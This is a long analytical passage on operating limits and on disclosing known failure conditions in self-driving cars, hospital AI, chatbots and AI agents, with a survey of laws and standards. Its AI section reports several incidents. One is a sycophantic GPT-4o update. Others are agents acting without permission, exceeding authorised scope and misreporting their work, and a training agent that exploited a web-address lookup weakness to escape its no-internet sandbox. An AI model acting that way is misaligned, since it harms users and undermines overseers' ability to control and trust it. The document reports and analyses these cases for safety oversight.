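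These averages could be correct and still not show how the cars handle closed lanes or school buses. The incidents behind those two recalls involved no collisions, so crash counts don't include them. They do include a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA, which is investigating, the child ran out from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries. A careful human driver might have hit the child too, so that crash alone is weak evidence of a failure condition.

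As with Cruise's human benchmark, a rare condition barely affects the average even when it causes crashes. If one mile in 100,000 ran through a freeway closure, and Waymo's cars were 100 times as likely as human drivers to have a serious crash there, the company could still truthfully report a reduction of about 95%.

A rate per mile can also make a failure look rarer than it is for the people exposed to it. The 12 school-bus citations fell within about seven weeks, when the fleet was driving roughly two million miles a week, which works out to one citation per 1.2 million miles. But if a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, the rate is one citation per 120 stopped buses, not counting uncited violations. Human drivers may do no better. Five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin that January morning, and Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people pass school buses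 illegally before it decided on the recall.

The averages support one good argument against narrowing the ODD. If Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers, keeping them off freeways could cause more injuries than it prevents, because some passengers will travel with human drivers instead. But the 95% figure covers all of Waymo's driving and may not hold on freeways. Construction workers also bear the risk, but they don't benefit from faster rides. After one repair had proved inadequate, California had good reason to ask for evidence about construction zones specifically.

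### What the filings show about earlier knowledge

None of Waymo's recall filings establishes that its developers knew of these failure conditions before the company approved the cars for service. Each chronology begins with an incident on the road: the one involving the San Antonio car for floods, the one in Phoenix on 11 April for construction zones, and a car's failure to wait for a school bus on 22 September 2025. In October 2025, NHTSA judged that similar school-bus incidents had probably happened before, based on its contact with Waymo about the Atlanta incident and on how far the cars had driven. It did not specify what it had learned from Waymo, so its judgement does not show whether anyone there knew of earlier incidents.

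The filings also do not show that the developers were unaware, because they contain no internal test results from before those dates. Someone may have seen a simulated car slow down for floodwater and then drive on, just as someone at the invented company saw the 71% figure. It is also possible that nobody tested this.

Waymo's decision to return to freeways in June is different, because by then the company had described the failure condition in a federal filing. It knew that its cars could enter construction zones at speed, and it judged that the new software had made freeway driving acceptably safe. The amended filing lists the improvements the software was supposed to make, but gives no failure rate from before or after the repair.

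## Does the same gap appear in medicine and in general-purpose AI?

Medical AI has operating limits too, although hospitals rarely call them an operational design domain. A model that reads scans or predicts illness works for certain patients, equipment, sites and routines of care.

| Part of the domain | Example | How a model could leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient group | Adults | Staff use it on a teenager |
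| Equipment | One maker's scanner | The hospital buys another scanner, which produces darker images |
| Site | A large teaching hospital | A small clinic with a different mix of illnesses adopts it |
| Workflow | Staff take blood soon after arrival | On a busy night, the results come hours later |

Hospital workflow has no close counterpart in driving. Every car on a street faces the same low sun, but two hospitals with similar patients may order blood tests at different times, which gives the same model different information about the same illness.

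### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages a patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score at which the software alerts staff. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using the records of 27,697 patients who had 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Those figures imply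 that about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5, which the researchers called "substantially worse" than Epic's own result.

Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low alert threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had left out the tuning that a hospital should do first. A higher threshold would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms, but it would also miss more patients with sepsis. The AUROC takes every possible threshold into account, so choosing a different one could not have improved it.

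Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers seem to have reported the same result as a weakness. They found that patients whom clinicians missed and the model caught made up only 7% of all sepsis patients, and 183 is about 7% of the roughly 2,700 hospitalisations with sepsis.

Much of the disagreement comes from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that identifying sepsis from billing codes alone was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a warning can count as correct even when it comes too late to be useful.

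In later external studies, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital could not have known where in that range the model would perform without testing it on its own patients.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, and the new version did better at every site.

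To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at each one that would flag 60% of the patients who later developed sepsis. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that flags 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
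| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Share of all sepsis cases flagged | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

A hospital cannot safely copy another hospital's alert threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases in the test, and the study's summary figures don't show how many fewer.

Epic found in internal tests that scores varied too much during a patient's first hour if complete blood count results were not yet available. It recommended disregarding those scores, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. This restriction is well written because it combines two conditions, as a rule about low sun and wet roads would, and hospital software can check both.

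However, Epic could not have calculated how much the restriction would reduce the model's benefit at each hospital, because that depends on how quickly staff take and process blood. At Michigan, nearly a third of sepsis patients had no reliable score before their sepsis began. The model flagged about 42% of all cases there in advance, so a manager who read only that it catches 60% of cases would overestimate its benefit.

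Wong and colleagues suggest two further reasons for the differences between sites. Sepsis that begins in hospital is probably harder to predict than sepsis present on arrival, and the two sites with the lowest AUROCs were specialist centres with more complicated patients. All four sites had tuned the model first, so the results do not apply to a hospital that skips this step. The study counted sepsis only in patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so it could not measure how often the model missed sepsis that doctors never treated.

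Over a 12-hour period, staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis. Silencing repeated alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but would not make individual alerts more accurate.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Google developed a model that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In earlier tests, it was about as accurate as specialists. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when nurses used it at 11 clinics in Thailand.

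In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%, because they fell below a set quality. A good photograph of the retina requires a wide pupil, which is easiest to get in a dark room, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images they thought they could read themselves. Patients whose images it rejected had to see a specialist, which could mean another trip. Slow internet connections caused further delays, because the clinics had to upload each photograph.

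The quality check worked as a runtime monitor should, keeping the model from giving answers based on poor images. The developers must have known that poor images were a problem, since they had built a check for them, but they had not established how often ordinary clinics would produce them. The equivalent for the pedestrian detector would be knowing the 71% detection rate but not how often cars encounter low sun on a wet road.

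### Untested limits and omitted ones

A hospital choosing a device often has to rely on the summary that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes for each device it clears. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed the summaries for 691 AI devices and found that 46.7% did not report the study design, 53.3% did not report the training sample size, and 95.5% lacked demographic information.

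Suppose a summary for a device that checks moles for cancer does not mention skin colour. The manufacturer may never have tested the device on dark skin, or it may have done so, found that the device missed 30% of cancers, and left the result out. A doctor reading the summary cannot tell which. A hospital or regulator could get an existing result by asking the manufacturer for it, but if nobody has done the test, somebody needs to recruit patients and run it.

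The FDA may also have seen results that the public summary leaves out, so the agency may have approved the device knowing its limits, even though doctors cannot rely on the summary to learn them.

The public evidence on the Epic model and the Thai clinics is consistent with developers not having measured the systems' limits in those settings. Neither case shows that a company hid a result from the people who approved the system. Epic's restriction on first-hour scores is an example of a developer finding a limit and disclosing it.

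### When the input can be any text

A general-purpose language model accepts whatever people write, which is the difficulty that Khlaaf hoped to address with ODDs for general AI systems.

Even a simple exclusion, such as a ban on medical advice, is hard to apply. A user who writes, "My chest feels tight after the gym," might be asking a medical question, complaining about a hard workout or drafting a short story. Software has to interpret the sentence before applying the rule, probably using another language model, which can also make mistakes.

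The dangerous condition may also develop gradually. A user might first say that they feel their colleagues dislike them, which is ordinary. Over the next fifty messages, the chatbot might keep agreeing that the colleagues are plotting, without any single message breaking a rule. Tests that ask only single questions would miss this.

Tools add another difficulty because a model that can run programs or use websites affects its surroundings. A user might reasonably ask a model to fix an error in a report, and the model might find a colleague's password and use it to change a shared database. Because this risk isn't apparent from the request, the developer has to limit what the model may do as well as what users may ask. The limits on the model's actions depend on what each user has authorised.

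Khlaaf adds that a system can cause harm while doing exactly what its makers intended. A 2025 update to ChatGPT shows why it matters to distinguish between meeting the makers' aims and being safe.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, for example for people's mental health.

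OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Good results for each change did not show that the combination was safe, as was also true of sun and rain in the pedestrian detector's ODD.

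Before the release, the company had several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| A release test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

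The people deciding whether to release the update knew that testers were uneasy about it, but the test results were favourable. They chose to release it because users in the trial had responded well. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

Unlike a finding lost in a closed ticket, this warning reached the people making the decision. But nobody had described the conditions in which the model behaved badly or measured how often it did so, which made "slightly off" hard to weigh against a table of good scores, even for a careful manager.

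A larger trial might not have helped. A pedestrian detector's miss counts as an error in testing, but when a chatbot tells an angry user that they are right to quit their job tonight, the user may click thumbs-up, and the answer counts as a success. Harmful answers can therefore raise the score, which is worse than merely being hidden in an average.

Rare conditions also involve many people at this scale. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If the update were dangerous for one user in 10,000, it would endanger 50,000 people, but a trial with 10,000 users would include only about one of them.

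By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours. A company can withdraw a chatbot update much faster than a carmaker can redesign a sensor, but people may already have acted on the chatbot's advice.

OpenAI then promised to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the evidence is a qualitative judgement and the trial results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a version before release, and publish known limitations with smaller updates. This account comes from the company itself and is unusually frank, but outsiders cannot check how many testers objected or exactly what they wrote.

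### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI paused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was meant to handle more complicated tasks with less human help. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, in internal tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

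The same model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, which was an improvement. The two results may be connected. A model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but the obstacle is sometimes a limit it should stay within.

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work. In this case, the finding reached the people deciding on the release, and they acted on it.

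The testers had identified particular behaviours, which gave their finding more weight than a general feeling that something was off. The decision also fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o episode, but the new process may not fully explain it, because the company was under much more pressure after its agents broke into outside systems that summer. The press accounts give no failure rate or threshold, so outsiders cannot judge how far the model fell short.

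The earlier release of GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, shows how much such a judgement depends on the test. After the summer's attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation to test whether a model would go beyond its authorised target to complete a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and the new model 0% of the time.

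The UK AI Security Institute, however, found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people rely on, in a simulation. Both results can be correct, because a model may stay within its limits in one kind of task and exceed them in another. Even for tasks like OpenAI's, 100 trials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 3%, by the rule of three.

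OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's safety tests. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A risk team would need to see that caution alongside the 0% figure.

### What happened next

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to the system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work.

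Poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI held back GPT-6.1, so at least part of the problem remained in GPT-6.2. The quoted comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show whether GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6.1. This time OpenAI released the model and documented the weakness, so users who read the card know to check that a job the model reports as finished is actually finished.

The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The pedestrian detector gives the same answer to the same image on a test computer and in a car, but a language model may behave differently when a task looks like a test. If it does, more testing of the same kind will not reveal how it behaves in use. thezvi suspects that recognising tests lowered the model's scores on some biology tests, but the evidence is mixed. One outside group found large improvements, and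 another found both gains and losses.

### Limits outside the model

The most useful lesson from driving may be that a restriction works best when the system does not have to recognise the condition itself, as with Waymo's freeway closures. Telling a language model to "stay within what the user authorised" is like telling a car to avoid construction zones, because the model has to work out where the limit is. A block on internet access is more like a freeway closure, because it does not depend on the model recognising the limit.

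Hospitals can set such limits too. The records system can withhold a sepsis score until the blood count arrives, whatever number the model produces.

These restrictions can also have gaps. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, used a weakness in the system that looks up web addresses to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor alerted the company after 15 minutes and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

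It cannot do the same for every customer, because many want a model that can browse websites and use their accounts. A company could give the model access to one folder instead of a whole computer, or require a person to approve each payment. With narrower access, the user has to trust the model's judgement less but step in more often.

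## What do laws and standards require developers to disclose?

Whether the company with the pedestrian detector must disclose the failure condition it knows about depends on where and how it sells the car. Rules differ on whether the company must declare its ODD, whether it must also list known failure conditions, who receives that list, and what happens if it leaves something out. Most regimes require developers to declare an ODD or an intended use. Their requirements for known failures vary much more, and several allow a developer to comply without disclosing the 71% figure recorded in the closed ticket.

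### California's deployment permit

California comes close to requiring the disclosure that the risk team needs. Its Department of Motor Vehicles finalised new rules on 28 April 2026, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. The department's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company that wants to offer rides or sell automated cars to identify the ODD and certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. The company must also identify "commonly-occurring or restricted conditions", such as fog, construction zones and wet road surfaces, in which the cars are designed not to operate or cannot operate reliably.

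On a fair reading, low sun on a wet road belongs on that list, because a detector that misses 29% of pedestrians is not reliable. But the rule does not set an error rate above which a system counts as unreliable, and most of its examples are single conditions. The company could consider low sun and wet roads separately, decide that the car handles each, and list neither.

The application must also include a "comprehensive description" of a safety case, covering failures of parts, the safety of the intended functionality, AI safety, cybersecurity and daily operations. The DMV may ask outside experts to help review it. But the company writes the description and can leave out the 71% figure when condensing the safety case, just as someone can when summarizing an evaluation.

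The testing requirement may not expose the problem either. For ordinary cars, the DMV requires 50,000 miles of automated driving throughout the intended ODD but sets no minimum for any one condition. If low sun on a wet road makes up 1% of driving, about 500 of those miles would be in that condition. For heavy trucks, the DMV requires 500,000 miles with a driver, in "all conditions under which" the system is meant to operate, and another 500,000 without one. The provision for ordinary cars has no similar wording.

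Applicants with a Level 4 system must report their test mileage, collisions, certain braking events and times when a car became stuck. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian but happens not to hit them, the failure may not fit any of these categories.

A company with a permit needs the DMV's approval before it adds a new area or road type, raises the top speed by more than 15 mph, or removes a condition from its list. Installing a retrained model is not among the changes that need approval, so the company could put a worse version of the detector in every car under its existing permit.

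A company can add an excluded condition without approval, so it can narrow its ODD quickly after an incident. To remove the condition, it must submit an updated safety case, pay $3,275 and, for ordinary cars, complete at least 25,000 test miles. A large fleet can cover that distance easily, but a small company that expects to fix its detector within three months may decide not to list the condition, to avoid having to remove it later.

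Whoever completes a plan or report for the application signs it under penalty of perjury. The California DMV can suspend a permit over incorrect or misleading information, and can do so immediately if the company has misrepresented the safety of its system. It can also restrict where, when and in what weather the cars drive, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways. The DMV would have to decide whether reporting a true figure of 98.0% is misleading if it conceals a lower figure of 71%, which the person who signed may never have seen.

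Developers give the DMV the list of conditions and tell local authorities the ODD and which roads the cars will use. Buyers must accept an agreement that explains the system's restrictions. Robotaxi passengers don't sign this agreement because they aren't buyers, and pedestrians receive no notice.

### When a weakness becomes a defect

Federal law applies later, when cars are already on the road. Under 49 CFR Part 573, a manufacturer must report a defect to NHTSA within five working days of determining that the defect is related to safety. The underlying statute applies when a manufacturer learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that it affects safety.

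The five days start when the company determines that there is a defect, not when a tester measures a failure. After a tester finds the 71%, the committee with the authority to make that determination may not meet for six weeks. Waymo, for example, filed its school-bus recall more than a month after its engineers had found the cause. NHTSA has long maintained, citing a 1983 court decision in a case against General Motors, that a company cannot avoid the duty to report by refusing to reach a conclusion. To enforce that, someone has to show afterwards that the company should have decided sooner.

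A Part 573 report must describe the defect and give a chronology of the main events that led to the determination, but it does not have to include an ODD. NHTSA publishes the report. A late or missing report can bring civil penalties of more than $100 million for a related series of violations. In California, the company must also send the DMV a copy on the day it files, and the DMV can immediately suspend the affected cars while the recall is open. These rules protect the public, but they also give managers a reason to wait a few more weeks before calling the problem a defect.

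NHTSA may offer more guidance. In October, the agency submitted a list of possible chapters to a UN working group, including safety cases, work zones and the monitoring of cars in use (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Guidance would describe what the agency hopes to see from developers but would not require them to provide it.

### Type-approval in Europe

In the European Union, an authority examines a vehicle design before the maker can sell it, a procedure called type-approval. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the rules for fully automated vehicles. According to its preamble, the authority assesses whether the maker's safety concept addresses the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks. The maker declares the ODD, maintains a safety management system and reports data from vehicles in use.

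A hazard the maker knows of should appear in the safety concept, but the maker chooses how to describe it. The file could include passing results for "pedestrian crosses, wet road" and "pedestrian crosses, low sun" but have no scenario with both a wet road and low sun.

The EU's general type-approval law, Regulation 2018/858, covers omissions more directly than the American rules do. Member states must have penalties for manufacturers that withhold data that could lead an authority to refuse an approval or order a recall. The European Commission can also impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle. A table reporting the 71% figure would probably count as such data. A closed ticket called "Low recall in slice 14" might also count, but the authority could act on it only after learning that it exists.

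### The United Nations regulation

Many countries outside the EU also use vehicle rules that governments negotiate through the UN. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum voted for an international regulation on automated driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as built around a safety case and a safety management system.

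Draft Regulation No. 185 was not yet binding in late 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments on 30 July, and it becomes binding unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying treaty object by 30 January 2027. Countries can also decline to apply it.

The forum approved a companion text under a second treaty. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security software vendor AUTOCRYPT, explains that countries have to write this text into their own laws, and that it also works where makers certify their own vehicles, as in the United States.

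Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and reports from vehicles in use than on strict pass-fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach suits machine learning, because no fixed set of track tests can include every combination of conditions. It also gives more weight to the manufacturer's own argument. A safety case ought to address every serious hazard the manufacturer knows of, but published summaries of the regulation do not mention a separate list of known failure conditions.

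According to AUTOCRYPT, an automated system must be at least as safe within its ODD as a competent human driver. That standard would reveal the detector's problem only if an authority applied it to particular conditions as well as to the average. GlobalAutoRegs records that the working party was still reviewing the guidance on interpretation in September. Another GlobalAutoRegs entry, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, defines the ODD as the conditions in which a feature "is designed to operate", so an ODD declaration would again describe what the maker intended.

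### Standards that companies choose to follow

Three voluntary standards would get the finding recorded more reliably than most of these laws. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and has developers look for triggering conditions and evaluate the risk from each. UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover, including the product's ODD, and calls for an independent assessment. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles, including the data and the argument that the AI is safe enough.

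A developer following the three standards would record the failure, but only for its own safety staff, an assessor or a customer. None of the standards obliges it to tell a regulator or the public. If the developer leaves something out, it can no longer claim to conform, and it may be in breach of a contract that required conformity. Developers also set many of their own acceptance criteria. If the criterion for the detector is 97% across the ODD, a careful team could find the weak condition and record it as acceptable.

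These standards gain some legal force when a regulator refers to them. California requires applicants to address the safety of the intended functionality and AI safety "in accordance with relevant standards and best practices", but it does not name the standards, so an applicant could justify using different ones.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) contains some of the most explicit duties to disclose known limits. Most of these duties do not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to type-approval law, but they do apply to software that ranks job applicants. Suppose such a tool recognises 98% of suitable candidates overall, but only 71% of those who have a career gap and send a scanned CV.

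Under Article 13, the developer must give the employer instructions that state the tool's expected accuracy, "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act does not expressly require an error rate for each circumstance, so the developer might write only that "accuracy may vary with document quality". That would give the employer no reason to look again at rejected applicants with career gaps.

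Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. The technical documentation must describe the system's limitations and its accuracy for particular groups, and must include test logs and signed test reports. Authorities can request this documentation, but for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, developers assess their own compliance and no outsider has to read it beforehand, so test results that show a failure could go unnoticed.

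A developer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies have lower caps. But the duties do not apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Medical devices and aircraft

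Under US medical device law, a manufacturer who seeks clearance for a device similar to one already on the market must declare the device's intended use and state that, to the best of the submitter's knowledge, "no material fact has been omitted". The labelling of a prescription device must include relevant hazards, contraindications and precautions. The law also treats labelling as misleading if it omits material facts, and the FDA can act against a device with misleading labelling.

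The statement covers only what the submitter knows. The person who signs it usually works in regulatory affairs and relies on a summary from the developers. If that summary gives only average performance, the statement can be honest and still omit a serious weakness in one group of patients.

Manufacturers can also ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and how they could affect risk. The plan covers cases where an approval stays in force after the model changes, which California's list of changes omits. Its usefulness depends on the tests it contains, and a test of overall accuracy alone would still not show the conditions in which the changed model fails.

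Under machine learning guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), applicants should define the ODD of the learned component itself, connect its parameters to the aircraft's operating conditions, and show that the data cover that ODD adequately. The guidance is not binding, but the certification rules for aircraft are, and they require an applicant for a type certificate to declare that it has identified no feature that may make the product unsafe for the intended use. An engineering manager who had seen only the 98.0% could sign such a declaration for a pedestrian detector in good faith, but could hardly do so after seeing the 71%.

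### Banks and the duty to challenge

US bank supervisors have focused on who reviews a model. Their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, was in force when JPMorgan's reviewers approved the faulty risk model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April and keeps its central idea of "effective challenge", which is that experts should examine a model critically throughout its life. These experts should be independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

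The guidance recommends that developers start by clearly stating the model's purpose, and that validation identify the model's limitations and errors. If a bank has to use a model before validation is complete, sound practice is to tell the people concerned about its limitations and consider controls, such as limits on its use. Good records also help a bank follow up on reviewers' recommendations, which JPMorgan failed to do.

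This information stays inside the bank, and the guidance does not require anyone to produce it. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), confirms that supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to comply. They can still act if poor management of a model amounts to an unsafe practice or breaks a law. The OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on the subject.

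The new guidance excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. It would still cover JPMorgan's model, which applied statistical theory. But JPMorgan's wrong formula was in a spreadsheet, and a bank could be tempted to leave a supporting spreadsheet out of the review. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, although the agencies plan to ask for comments on how banks use them.

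### The case against longer lists

Developers have reasonable objections to further disclosure duties. A detailed account of where a system fails can help competitors, lawyers who want to sue the company, and perhaps people who want to force the car to stop. Preparing separate lists for each state and country also costs money. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents replacing fragmented national approaches as a benefit of the UN regulation to manufacturers. Regulators can also ask for more than the law allows. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV accepted comments that one proposed provision went beyond the state's statute on emergency geofencing, and it changed the provision.

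A long list of conditions may also be too hard to use. Developers who fear penalties for omissions can list hundreds of conditions, burying important ones such as low sun on a wet road. The bank supervisors cited industry feedback as one reason for their revision, which lets banks match the effort to the risk.

These are better arguments against long or public disclosures than against disclosure itself. The company can state its finding, including how often the condition occurs, in four lines. Regulators can receive this in confidence, as they already do with other commercial secrets. The four lines would take less time to write than most of the documents above, and the risk team could use them.

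A harder objection to answer is that duties to report known failures penalise the companies that test most. A developer that checks every pair of conditions may find six failures and have to list them all, while a rival that measures only the average has nothing to list and looks safer. The duty can therefore discourage developers from looking for failures. A regulator could reduce the rival's advantage by also requiring applicants to state which combinations they tested and how many pedestrians each test included. The rival's application would then show that it had not tested the combinations in which the other developer found failures.

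The table compares what each regime requires.

| Regime | Must the developer declare a domain? | Must it list known failure conditions? | Who receives the list? | What can follow an omission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California permit | Yes, the ODD | Yes, where the car cannot operate reliably | The DMV | Restriction or suspension |
| US defect reports (Part 573) | No | Only after it determines that there is a safety defect | NHTSA, which publishes the report | Civil penalties |
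| EU type-approval | Yes, the ODD | As hazards in the safety concept | The approval authority | Penalties, loss of approval |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (pending) | Yes, the ODD | Through the safety case | The approval authority | Refusal or loss of approval |
| ISO 21448, UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes | Yes, in internal records | Safety staff, assessors, customers | Loss of the claim to conform |
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Yes, the intended purpose | Yes, known and foreseeable circumstances | The organisation using the system, and authorities on request | Fines |
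| US medical devices | Yes, the intended use | Yes, as hazards and precautions | The FDA and clinicians | Action over misleading labels |
| EASA guidance and certification rules | Yes, including the learned component's ODD | Any known unsafe feature prevents the required declaration | EASA | Refusal or loss of the certificate |
| US bank guidance | Recommended, as a statement of purpose | Recommended | Reviewers and users inside the bank | Usually nothing |

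## Which practices carry a finding through to the approval?

The company with the pedestrian detector measured the 71% figure, then gradually lost it as people summarised each other's summaries. A single record that stays with the finding from the test log to the approval document would make such a figure harder to lose. The record holds the condition, error rate, uncertainty and frequency, along with what the risk team needs to make a decision and later check that somebody carried it out.

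| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | Sun below 15 degrees and a wet road surface |
| Error rate | 87 of 300 pedestrians missed (29%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 34%) |
| Frequency | 1.5% of test images, 4% of winter encounters in the target city, 12% of encounters in the proposed northern city |
| Severity | Death or serious injury, with nobody driving |
| Restriction | No driverless trips while the sun is below 15 degrees and the road may be wet |
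| Runtime check | Sun's elevation from the clock and position, rain in the past three hours from a weather service |
| Owner | A named engineer, with a deputy |
| Model version | Detector 4.2 |
| Expiry | The next model version, the next new city or 31 March, whichever comes first |

The severity entry includes the fact that nobody is driving, since a miss matters less when someone else is watching. In the aircraft example from Pai, losing the camera's alert counts as a minor failure, with a limit of one per 1,000 flight hours, because the pilots are also looking for the signs.

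### Exclude, monitor or accept

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) estimates risk by multiplying how often a scenario occurs by the probability of a crash in that scenario and by the consequences of the crash, then summing the results across the ODD. The record has an entry relevant to each factor, so the risk team can see what each possible decision would change.

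Suppose the car's radar misses 5% of pedestrians, independently of the camera. In the target city in winter, about one in every 1,700 pedestrian encounters would then involve low sun, a wet road and a miss by both sensors (0.04 × 0.29 × 0.05). Most of those people would not be in the car's path, so this is not a collision rate.

If the team excludes the condition, the cars encounter it less often. A rule based on recent rain might cover 90% of the time when the road is wet and the sun is low, which would reduce the figure to one in 17,000. The team could instead have the cars slow to 20 km/h whenever the runtime check finds low sun and recent rain. The cars would still fail to detect as many people, but they would have more time to react, and any collisions would be less severe.

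The team could also accept the risk. Nothing would change on the road, but the approval document would state the one-in-1,700 figure and who had accepted the risk.

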